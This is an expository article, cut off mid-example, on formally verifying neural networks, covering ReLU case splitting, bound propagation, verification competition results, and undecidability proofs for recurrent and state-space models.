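# How Recurrence Limits the Formal Verification of Neural Networks

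## What is being proved, and where recurrence enters a model

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that it behaves in a specified way on every input in a specified set. The methods come from software verification, where engineers prove, for instance, that a program always terminates. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) points out that a neural network follows a precise sequence of instructions, even though nobody writes it line by line. Proofs about it are therefore possible in principle. Deciding what to prove is harder, because nobody can write down the exact conditions under which a picture shows a dog. Narrower properties can be stated exactly, such as that a slightly altered picture keeps its label or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender.

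Proving such a property for a network that computes its answer in one fixed pass is a finite problem, though often a very hard one. Many models are recurrent, meaning they carry numbers from one step to the next, run the same layers several times, or take their own output as new input. Recurrence enlarges what a proof has to cover, and in some cases it rules out any automatic method that always reaches an answer.

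### Proof and testing on a very small network

A feedforward network is a stack of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input, and no output feeds back into the same layer or an earlier one. Each layer takes a vector x and computes f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants and f is a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. Much of the verification literature assumes the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each entry of Ax + b separately.

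Bollig gives an example with two inputs, three intermediate values and one output:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

This network computes the larger of its two inputs, which can be proved for all of its infinitely many possible inputs by checking two cases. The last two terms add up to x₂, whatever the sign of x₂. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first term equals x₁ − x₂ and the total is x₁. Otherwise the first term is zero and the total is x₂.

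He then gives a network of the same shape with less tidy weights (0.33, −0.1, 1.03 and so on) and lists three of its outputs: 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). A tester who had only these three results might well conclude that this network also computes the maximum, to within 0.25. But for the input (−5, −5) it outputs 0.07, when the maximum is −5. The three tests missed this error because they used only positive coordinates.

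More tests would have caught this one, but it is hard to know when to stop testing. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can move by at most one grey level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. No test suite covers a noticeable fraction of them.

### The verification query

A verification query specifies a network, a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden output condition. The task is to determine whether any allowed input produces the forbidden output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines such queries for VNN-LIB, the query language that many verification tools share. A VNN-LIB query declares one or more networks and lists assertions about their inputs and outputs. It is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. The assertions usually describe the failure, so "unsatisfiable"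 means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

The usual property to prove about an image classifier is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not alter the classification. For a picture x\* that the network labels c, the allowed inputs are all pictures x within a small distance ε of x\*, and the forbidden condition is that some other label scores higher than c. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) writes this property as a single inequality: f(x)_c − f(x)_i ≥ 0 for every x within ε of x\* and every label i, where f(x)_i is the network's score for label i. A single allowed picture that makes this difference negative for some label disproves the property.

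A query must also specify what kind of numbers the network computes with. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in exact and double-precision arithmetic, but 0 in single precision, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds at every operation. Under the standard of Roy and colleagues, verifiers may now do this only if the query declares the inputs and outputs as real numbers. The choice of number type matters even more for recurrent models, because it can determine whether any algorithm for the verification problem exists.

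### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a query and returns a proof that the property holds, a counterexample, or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always terminates with a correct proof or counterexample.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. For example, a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Useful sound verifiers often compute an over-approximation, a simple set that contains every value the network can reach and usually others too. If the whole set is safe, so is the network. If part of the set is unsafe, the network may still be safe because it can't reach any of the unsafe values. In that case, the verifier returns "don't know" even though the property is true, as *FAME* (2026) describes.

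A program that searches for a bad input and returns "true" whenever it finds none is unsound, because it may have missed one. Szász and colleagues observe that such a program still counts as complete under their definition, which requires only that every true property get the answer "true". PyRAT's developers use "complete" more strictly. They call their verifier complete for ReLU networks because, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. This stricter sense is the one that matters when asking whether a class of models can be verified at all.

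The field's annual competition penalises wrong answers but not failures to answer. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. One run is enough to check a counterexample, but there is no similarly quick way to check a claim that none exists.

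### Models that read sequences

An image classifier has a fixed number of inputs. A model for text has to cope with sequences of any length, and the oldest neural design for this is the recurrent network. It keeps a state, a vector of fixed size, and updates it once for each input symbol:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the symbol at step t, encoded as a vector, and hₜ is the state after the model has read it. A second function turns the state into an output, yₜ = g(hₜ). Because the function f is the same at every step, a fixed set of weights can process an email of ten words or ten thousand. In Bollig's example of a spam filter, the network reads the email word by word, and the user compares the final output, a score, with a threshold. In the theoretical literature, a model accepts a sequence when its final output meets such a condition, and rejects it otherwise.

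The state-space model is a more recent relative. In the definition of Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, each layer updates its state by

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

where gate(xₜ) is a matrix and inc(xₜ) a vector. The old state enters only through multiplication by the matrix, so for any given input symbol the update is linear in the state. The nonlinear work happens afterwards, when a feedforward network computes the layer's output from hₜ and xₜ. In some designs the matrix is the same for every symbol. In others it depends on the symbol but is diagonal, so that each number in the state evolves separately from its neighbours.

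A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, has no such state. Within a layer, the vector at each position gets a score against the vector at every position in the text. The layer turns the scores into weights, forms the weighted sum of the (linearly transformed) vectors, and combines the result with the vector already at that position. For position m this sum is

yₘ = Σᵢ aₘᵢ · W xᵢ

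with aₘᵢ the weight that position m gives to position i, and W a matrix. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the encoder form, which processes the whole text and ends with a single verdict. The number of layers is fixed, but the number of vectors grows with the text, whereas a recurrent network has to squeeze everything it has read into a state of constant size.

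A typical property for all of these models is that they accept no input containing a symbol from a given list, which might hold keywords of known malicious messages. The allowed inputs in the query are then all sequences with at least one listed symbol, and the forbidden output is acceptance. Unlike the inputs in a robustness query, these sequences have no maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are already 2.5 billion sequences of length two.

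Theorists usually simplify the question further, to the satisfiability problem, which is whether the model accepts any input at all. Checking the listed-symbol property reduces to this problem. For a state-space model, we can add a counter to the state that goes up by 1 at each listed symbol and otherwise stays the same. We then change the output so that the new model accepts only when the old one would accept and the counter is at least 1. In exact arithmetic, the new model accepts some input precisely when the property fails. Conversely, if the list contains the entire vocabulary, the property holds exactly when the model accepts no non-empty sequence, so checking it amounts to solving the satisfiability problem with the answer reversed. If satisfiability is hard for some class of models, checking properties of this kind is therefore hard for them too, which is why Sälzer and colleagues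 treat satisfiability as the baseline.

### Degrees of difficulty

A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, however long it takes. No verifier can be both sound and complete for an undecidable class. Bollig proves that verification is undecidable for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic and inputs of any length. Sound verifiers that sometimes return "unknown" are still possible, as are proofs for particular networks.

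Decidable questions still differ enormously in cost. Computer scientists measure cost against the size of the question, here roughly the space it takes to write down the network and the property. Growth is polynomial if the cost rises like a fixed power of that size, and exponential if it can double with every added unit. At size 100, a quadratic cost is 10,000 steps, while 2¹⁰⁰ steps is about a million trillion trillion. Four classes come up repeatedly in work on sequence models:

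- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, such as a counterexample, that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation runs for exponentially long.
- NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence and the time to check it may be exponentially large.
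- EXPSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with an exponential amount of memory.

Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete even for ReLU feedforward networks, the easiest case in this subject.

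### Three places for recurrence

A model is recurrent over its input when it updates a state once for each symbol it reads. Examples are the spam filter and any state-space language model processing a document.

Recurrence over depth repeats layers instead. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces any output, which deepens the computation without advancing the sequence. In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* that OpenAI had used this method in part of Astra, then its forthcoming flagship model.

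Language models ordinarily generate text through recurrence over the output. The model produces a token (a word or piece of a word), appends it to the text, and processes the longer text to produce the next token. Kahn describes a reasoning model as writing its intermediate steps to a scratch pad and passing them back through all the layers until it produces the final answer. A transformer with no recurrence inside a single pass therefore becomes recurrent when it generates text, and one model can easily combine two or three of these forms of recurrence.

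The number of repetitions matters at least as much as where they occur in the model. If a looped transformer always runs its block eight times, eight copies of the block in a row compute exactly the same function, so the loop is only a compact way of writing a deeper network. Raschka, a writer on language-model architectures, makes the similar point that reused layers add hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. A recurrent network on inputs of exactly fifty symbols can also be written out as a fixed number of copies, as can a chatbot cut off after fifty tokens. The copies may make the verification query far too large to solve in practice, but it is still a query about a finite network.

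If the number of repetitions has no limit, no finite number of copies can cover every input. Imagine a filter that counts occurrences of one word and, because of a flaw in its training, accepts everything once the count passes 1,000. A proof that the filter works on inputs of up to 1,000 words would be correct, but it would not cover the failure that can occur at word 1,001. The number of steps a proof covers is called its horizon, and a proof with a shorter horizon would miss the flaw too.

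The standard query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, has the same limit. Each declared input has a fixed shape, and a query contains a finite list of networks. An engineer can write a query about twenty steps by declaring the same network twenty times and equating the state that leaves each copy with the state that enters the next, but the grammar cannot express "for every number of steps". A proof that covers every number of steps needs an argument about the update rule that holds no matter how often the rule has already run.

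## How feedforward networks are verified, and how far the methods reach

A recurrent model that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network, so what we can prove about it depends on the methods for verifying feedforward networks. For ReLU networks, some of these methods always finish with the right answer, but they can take a long time.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

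Each entry of a layer's output comes from one unit, which applies ReLU to its weighted sum z. The unit is on and returns z when z ≥ 0, and it is off and returns 0 when z ≤ 0.

If we fix which units are on, each unit computes a linear function, and so does the whole network. This choice also restricts the inputs, but only by linear inequalities, with z ≥ 0 for each unit that is on and z ≤ 0 for each unit that is off. These inequalities and the conditions of the verification query form a single system of linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether it has a solution. A network with n units has 2ⁿ on/off patterns, so checking each one settles the query.

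The maximum network from the previous section, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), has three units and therefore eight patterns. Take the query in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the forbidden condition is an output above 1.2. Since x₂ is never negative here, we can treat the second unit as on and the third as off, which leaves two patterns:

- If the first unit is on, then x₁ ≥ x₂ and the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. The forbidden condition becomes x₁ > 1.2, which contradicts x₁ ≤ 1.
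- If the first unit is off, then x₁ ≤ x₂ and the output is x₂. The forbidden condition becomes x₂ > 1.2, which contradicts x₂ ≤ 1.

The other six patterns are possible only where x₂ = 0, and they give the same outputs there. No pattern has a solution, so the property holds.

Bollig states the same idea in linear real arithmetic, a logical language with addition, multiplication by fixed fractions, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". A unit with weighted sum z and output y becomes the formula "z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". Chaining these formulas gives a description of the whole network that is only polynomially longer than the list of weights.

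An algorithm can decide every statement in this language, so verifying ReLU networks is decidable. Bollig's version represents real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that make the formula true. It also covers properties that do not fit the usual query format, such as whether every possible output value results from some input.

### Why the worst case is hard

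Enumerating patterns works for three units. With 300 units, which is still a tiny network, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published the first proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, in the paper that introduced their solver Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange later proved that the problem is hard even for very simple networks. Case splitting shows that the problem is in NP, because any counterexample produces a short on/off pattern of ReLUs, and linear programming can quickly check whether that pattern allows a counterexample.

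For the other half, Bollig follows Sälzer and Lange and translates a classic hard problem into a verification query. The problem is to find true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃". Give the network one input r for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

equals 0 if all three variables are false, and 1 otherwise. (For a negated variable, put 1 − r in place of r.) Adding up these terms for k clauses gives k exactly when every clause is true.

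One gap remains, because the inputs could be fractions. Setting all three to 1/3 would also satisfy the clause. The network therefore gets one more output for each variable,

ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. The query asks whether some input makes all of these outputs zero and the sum equal to k. The clause problem is NP-complete, so verification is NP-hard. The construction needs only one layer of ReLU units, so depth is not what makes verification hard. The on/off choice is: without ReLU units, the same kind of query reduces to a single linear program.

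But NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it is a poor predictor of how hard a particular query will be. The 2025 verification competition, VNN-COMP, included 100 queries built in nearly this way from random lists of clauses with 2 to 100 variables. Kaulen and colleagues report that three of the seven ranked tools answered all 100 correctly. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of computing sound bounds, solved ten and gave 33 wrong answers.

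### Computing bounds without listing the cases

Practical verifiers try to avoid checking most of the cases by using bound propagation, which pushes an over-approximation of the inputs through the network layer by layer. If the resulting bounds on the output exclude the forbidden condition, the computation is a certificate, meaning a proof that covers every allowed input.

The simplest version, interval bounds, gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit and ignores how the numbers depend on one another. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit returns a value between 0 and 1. The second unit does too, and the third returns 0. The output is therefore at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.2. The output can't actually reach 2, because x₂ would have to be 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second.

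Linear relaxations keep track of some of these dependencies. In CROWN, a method from 2018 on which several leading tools build, a unit whose weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 has two straight lines as its bounds:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each unit by one of its lines, until it has a linear function of the inputs. The largest value of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to compute.

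For the first unit of the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The second unit is always on and contributes exactly x₂. Together they give

output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

The terms in x₂ now partly cancel, which intervals could not achieve. The bound is better, but it is still above 1.2.

The slope α matters when the verifier needs a lower bound. Suppose the property is that the output is never less than x₁. The lower line gives

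output − x₁ ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − x₁ = (1 − α)(x₂ − x₁)

With α = 0 the worst case is −1 and the proof fails, but with α = 1 it is 0 and the proof succeeds. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Other verifiers use geometric shapes instead of pairs of lines. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes, and NNV and nnenum use star sets, which are more general. All of these over-approximations can lose precision at every layer, which becomes a serious obstacle when a recurrent model applies the same layer many times.

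### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the query and bound each part separately. In the example, only the first unit is undecided, so the verifier splits on whether it is on or off. If it is on, it contributes exactly x₁ − x₂ and the output is x₁. If it is off, the output is x₂. In both cases the bound drops from 1.5 to 1, the true maximum, which proves the property.

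Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier picks an undecided unit, creates one subproblem for each mode, and computes new bounds for both. It discards any subproblem whose bounds already exclude the forbidden condition and splits the rest further, while a separate search looks for counterexamples. In the worst case, the verifier fixes every unit and only a linear program remains, so the procedure always terminates on a ReLU network. Good bounds let the verifier discard a subproblem early, along with all the patterns inside it.

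Much recent work aims to discard more subproblems. β-CROWN includes each split's inequality in the bound computation. NeuralSAT, using a technique from logic solvers, records impossible combinations of modes so that it can skip them elsewhere.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting the example at x₂ = 0.5 gives linear bounds of about 1.17 for the lower half and 1.33 for the upper half. The first bound is low enough to prove the property on the lower half, and two more cuts prove it on the upper half. But no finite number of these cuts can prove the sharp limit of 1 with this relaxation, because the box that touches the corner (1, 1) always gets a bound slightly above 1. Splitting the unit proves that limit immediately. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

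### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

Case splitting works because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid function, eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), and the similar function tanh have no straight pieces, so no finite list of modes reduces them to linear inequalities. Describing them exactly requires exponentials. Tarski proved that arithmetic on the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable. Tarski's exponential function problem is the question of whether it remains decidable when exponentials are added, and Bollig lists it as open.

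Bollig also presents a theorem that links verification to this problem. For networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic function ln(1 + ReLU(z)), an algorithm that decides all statements in his full specification language would yield one that decides all statements of arithmetic with exponentials, and vice versa.

One direction of the theorem is simple, since y is the sigmoid of z exactly when y(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ. The other direction requires expressing exponentials and products through statements about networks. The logarithmic unit gives ln r for r ≥ 1, and a combination of the other functions gives it for r between 0 and 1. Swapping input and output turns the logarithm into an exponential, and for positive numbers xy equals e to the power ln x + ln y. The theorem does not include softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights in a transformer. But softmax can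 also be defined exactly with exponentials and products, so a decision procedure for that arithmetic would cover it.

In practice, sound verifiers still work on networks with sigmoid, tanh or softmax, because all three functions have computable bounds. For a query over a bounded box of inputs, a verifier that keeps cutting the box into smaller pieces will eventually prove any property that holds with some margin and find any violation that has some margin. It can run forever only if the worst case lies exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the property. The main practical drawback is slower verification, since curved functions usually need more cuts than ReLU.

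### What the tools can solve

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition. One withdrew, and the organisers ran the other seven teams' tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Whoever proposed a benchmark set a time limit for each query, and the rules limited each benchmark to six hours in total. Kaulen and colleagues give the following results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

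| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Image classification, short time limit (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85% |
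| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |

Verification methods have improved considerably on the aircraft benchmark, whose networks have 300 ReLU units each. The benchmark's queries originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

Parameter count alone predicts verification difficulty poorly. The image-generation networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, within small ranges. The CIFAR-100 networks are far smaller but have 3,072 varying inputs, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third of those queries unsolved after 100 seconds each. That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

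The official CIFAR-100 ranking put NNV first, with 190 of 200 properties reported as proved, but this result is suspect because α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. The two tools must therefore conflict on at least 19 properties, so NNV's 95% is not a reliable proof rate. Part of the problem is that machine arithmetic only approximates real arithmetic, and rounding can make a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another.

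The allowed input changes are often very small. In one robotics benchmark, PyRAT solved all 100 queries about image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the queries only covered camera movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof is valid, but it covers far less than a user would normally mean by "robust to camera movement".

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 queries, in 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, for the July 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second, ahead of the established tools PyRAT and NeuralSAT. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and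 never splits a query, came ninth.

The largest network in the benchmark table is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. In 2026 it moved from the extended track to the regular track, where its 18 queries had an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some queries vary a single pixel and others vary every pixel.

Recurrent networks are almost absent from this record. The developers of α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT say their tools can handle them, but the organisers' summary of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 lists no recurrent network. The competition therefore provides good evidence about verifying fixed-depth networks but very little about verifying networks that repeat steps.

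### Transformers with a fixed number of tokens

Fixing the number of tokens turns a transformer into a feedforward computation, so bound propagation applies. Attention makes the bounds harder to compute because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and because softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the others.

The competition's transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They have two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation), and they cut each image into square patches that serve as tokens. The designers kept the models shallow and narrow and replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler operation. These choices reduced accuracy, and the two models classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. The benchmark allows each pixel to change by one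 level out of 255.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removed one source of looseness. At an attention layer, a verifier typically has only an interval for each score, and it needs the smallest possible softmax-weighted average of known coefficients c₁, …, c_K, one for each of K tokens. Earlier methods bounded softmax first and then combined the result with the coefficients. The new method solves the combined problem exactly.

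If all scores but one are fixed, raising the remaining score either moves the average steadily in one direction or leaves it unchanged. The average therefore reaches its minimum at some combination in which every score is at an end of its interval. There are 2ᴷ such combinations, but only K + 1 need to be checked. When the tokens are sorted by coefficient, those with the smallest coefficients take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest, so only the cut-off point is unknown.

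For example, three tokens might have coefficients 0, 1 and 2, with each exponentiated score between 1 and 2. The four candidates give averages of 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.75. If we bounded each weight separately, each could be as low as 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2, giving a bound of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. This is too low because the three weights must add up to 1, so they cannot all be 0.2.

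Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi verified small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, allowing each pixel to change by up to 3% of its full range. For a model with 16 tokens, the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 20.3% under plain CROWN to 77.8%. For a model with 49 tokens, it rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits and a limit of 2%, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

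The gains shrink further when the model includes the layers that normally surround attention. A model with one complete transformer block, a width of 32 and four attention heads correctly classified 70.8% of clothing images. At a limit of 2%, the new method combined with CROWN certified 14.0% of all tested images, up from 5.6%.

These results are an improvement, but the paper proves that no sound method can obtain a better bound from the score intervals alone. Further progress at this step requires information that the intervals discard, such as which scores rise and fall together. Exhaustive search is a slow alternative. On artificial attention blocks with only four tokens, branch and bound averaged 268 to 395 seconds per query and still certified fewer cases than the new method, which took less than a tenth of a second.

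Language models in use have more parameters and layers, and they accept longer inputs. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a context window of 2,048 tokens. It had more than two million times as many parameters as the competition's transformers, and the models tested in *Vertex-Softmax* had only one block.

Verifying a language system can currently mean verifying only one part of it, as in the safeNLP benchmark. A separate language model converts each sentence into a vector, and the verifier analyses only a 4,000-parameter classifier that takes 30 numbers from this conversion as input. A certificate covers every point in a box around the vectors of some sample rewordings of a sentence. Because the proof does not cover the language model, it does not establish that other rewordings would fall inside the box.

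For full-size language models, researchers offer other kinds of guarantees. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mention a method that certifies a filter placed around the model against a limited class of malicious prompts, statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts, and monitors that enforce explicit rules while the model runs. These methods can be useful, but none proves how the network itself behaves on every allowed input.

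The transformer proofs also each apply to only one input length, and faster verification would not remove this limit. A certificate for a 49-token classifier does not cover a 50-token version with the same weights.

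## Why no algorithm can verify every model that reads inputs of any length

For recurrent networks with exact arithmetic, no verifier that covers all input lengths at once can be both sound and complete. Such a verifier would make separate certificates for each length unnecessary. The proof is a reduction from a problem that no algorithm can solve. It translates each instance of that problem into a question about a network, so a verifier that always answered these questions correctly would also solve the original problem.

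### A machine that tracks probabilities

Bollig builds the reduction in two stages, with a probabilistic finite automaton in between. This machine has a fixed number of nodes, and with each letter it reads, it randomly moves to another node or stays where it is. A vector p holds the probability of being at each node. Each letter a has its own matrix P(a), whose column i lists the probabilities of moving from node i to each of the nodes. Reading a replaces p with P(a)·p. Some nodes are final, and the automaton's value on a string is the total probability of ending at a final node. The automaton accepts the string if this value is at least a given threshold.

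Bollig's example has two nodes and two letters. The machine starts at node 1, the only final node. On the letter a, it goes from either node to node 1 with probability 1/3 and to node 2 with probability 2/3. On the letter b, it switches nodes.

| String read so far | Probability of node 1 | Probability of node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| ab | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| abb | 1/3 | 2/3 |
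| abba | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| abbab | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With a threshold of 1/2, the automaton accepts ab and abbab and rejects the other three non-empty strings.

### The same update in a ReLU network

A simple recurrent network applies one fixed matrix to its state at every step, whereas the automaton switches matrices with the letter. Bollig gets around this by splitting each node into one copy per letter, so that the copy also records which letter came last. The example then has four nodes: 1a, 2a, 1b and 2b. After an a, only 1a and 2a can have any probability, and after a b, only 1b and 2b can. The two matrices therefore fill different rows, and a single matrix P can hold both:

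- 1a receives 1/3 of the total probability.
- 2a receives 2/3 of the total probability.
- 1b receives the old probabilities of 2a and 2b.
- 2b receives the old probabilities of 1a and 1b.

The network's update is

hₜ = ReLU(P·hₜ₋₁ + C·xₜ − 1)

where C·xₜ equals 1 in the entries that belong to the current letter and 0 in the rest. The right entries keep their value and the wrong ones lose 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, every wrong entry ends up at or below zero, and ReLU sets it to 0.

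For the string ab, the state after the first letter is (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0). Multiplying by P gives (1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The current letter is b, so the network subtracts 1 from the first two entries, which gives (−2/3, −1/3, 2/3, 1/3). ReLU then changes the negative entries to 0, which gives (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3). These are the probabilities in the table.

The output layer adds up the probabilities of the final nodes, subtracts the threshold and applies the sigmoid function, which is at least 1/2 exactly when its input is at least 0. The network's score is therefore at least 1/2 on exactly the strings that the automaton accepts. The translation is exact and works for every probabilistic automaton with rational probabilities and a rational threshold.

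### Why nobody can decide whether an automaton reaches its threshold

The two-node example is easy to analyse because its value is always 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Other automata can take infinitely many values, so they can store whole strings as numbers. Bollig uses this to encode Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Given a finite list of pairs of binary strings, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of these pairs, with repetitions allowed, makes the first strings joined in order equal to the second strings joined in order.

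Take the pairs A = (10, 101) and B = (11, 1). The sequence AB solves this instance, since 10 followed by 11 and 101 followed by 1 both give 1011. In general, the shortest solution can be arbitrarily long.

A two-node automaton can store a binary string in the probability p of being at its second node. Reading 0 changes p to p/2, and reading 1 changes it to 1/2 + p/2. Starting from 0, the string 1011 produces 1/2, 1/4, 5/8 and finally 13/16, which is 0.1101 in binary, with the string's digits in reverse order. Two different strings give different numbers if both start with 1, but 1 and 01 both give 1/2. A simple recoding of the pairs guarantees that both strings start with 1.

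Now build two such automata that read the letters A and B. On the letter A, the first performs the updates for 10 and the second performs the updates for 101. On B, they perform the updates for 11 and for 1. Call their values p and q. Tossing a fair coin at the start, and then running either the first automaton or the second with its answer reversed, gives an automaton with the value

v = (p + 1 − q)/2

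which equals 1/2 exactly when p = q, that is, when the two joined strings match. After A, p is 1/4 and q is 5/8, so v is 5/16. After AB, both are 13/16 and v is 1/2.

The last step turns "exactly 1/2" into a threshold by running two independent copies of the combined automaton and accepting if the first accepts and the second rejects. The value is v(1 − v), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at v = 1/2. In the example it is about 0.215 after A and 0.25 after AB.

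So some string reaches the threshold 1/4 exactly when the instance of Post's correspondence problem has a solution. The ReLU network that simulates this automaton accepts some input under the same condition. An algorithm for the satisfiability problem of recurrent networks would therefore decide Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

### Networks that run programs

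An older proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite program and an unlimited tape for storage. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine with only a linear slowdown.

Their construction splits the tape into two stacks, one for each side of the reading head, and stores each stack as a single number. One encoding writes the symbol 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and the symbol 1 as the digit 3, so a stack with 0 on top and 1 below is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. As *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a network needs only linear operations and clamping to the range from 0 to 1 to handle such a stack. It reads the top symbol of a stack q by clamping 4q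 − 2, which here is −1/4 and becomes 0. It removes that 0 by computing 4q − 1, which leaves 3/4, the code for a stack containing only a 1. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), a machine with m control states needs 10m + 30 units.

*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) objects that this is far from normal use, because the simulated machine may need any number of steps, whereas a practical recurrent network takes one step per input symbol. The difference hardly matters for verification, because we can feed the network a meaningless padding symbol at every step. Checking whether the network accepts at least one input then amounts to checking whether the machine ever halts.

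Siegelmann and Sontag's result shows that verification can be undecidable even when the network's size is fixed. Bollig's proof leaves this open because his networks grow with the number of string pairs. Siegelmann and Sontag describe one network of about 1,000 units, with fixed weights, that can run any program it receives as input. No algorithm can tell for every program whether this network will ever finish.

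### State-space models that check a written run

Alsmann and Lange prove that state-space models are powerful enough for such constructions, even though they update their state linearly. In their proof, the model checks a computation instead of carrying it out.

The computation is that of a Minsky machine, a program with two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line either adds 1 to a counter and moves to another line, or tests a counter. If the tested counter is positive, the machine subtracts 1 from it and goes to one line, and if it is zero, goes to a different line. These machines are as powerful as Turing machines, and no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it reaches its final line.

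Here is a very small one:

- Line 0: add 1 to the first counter and go to line 1.
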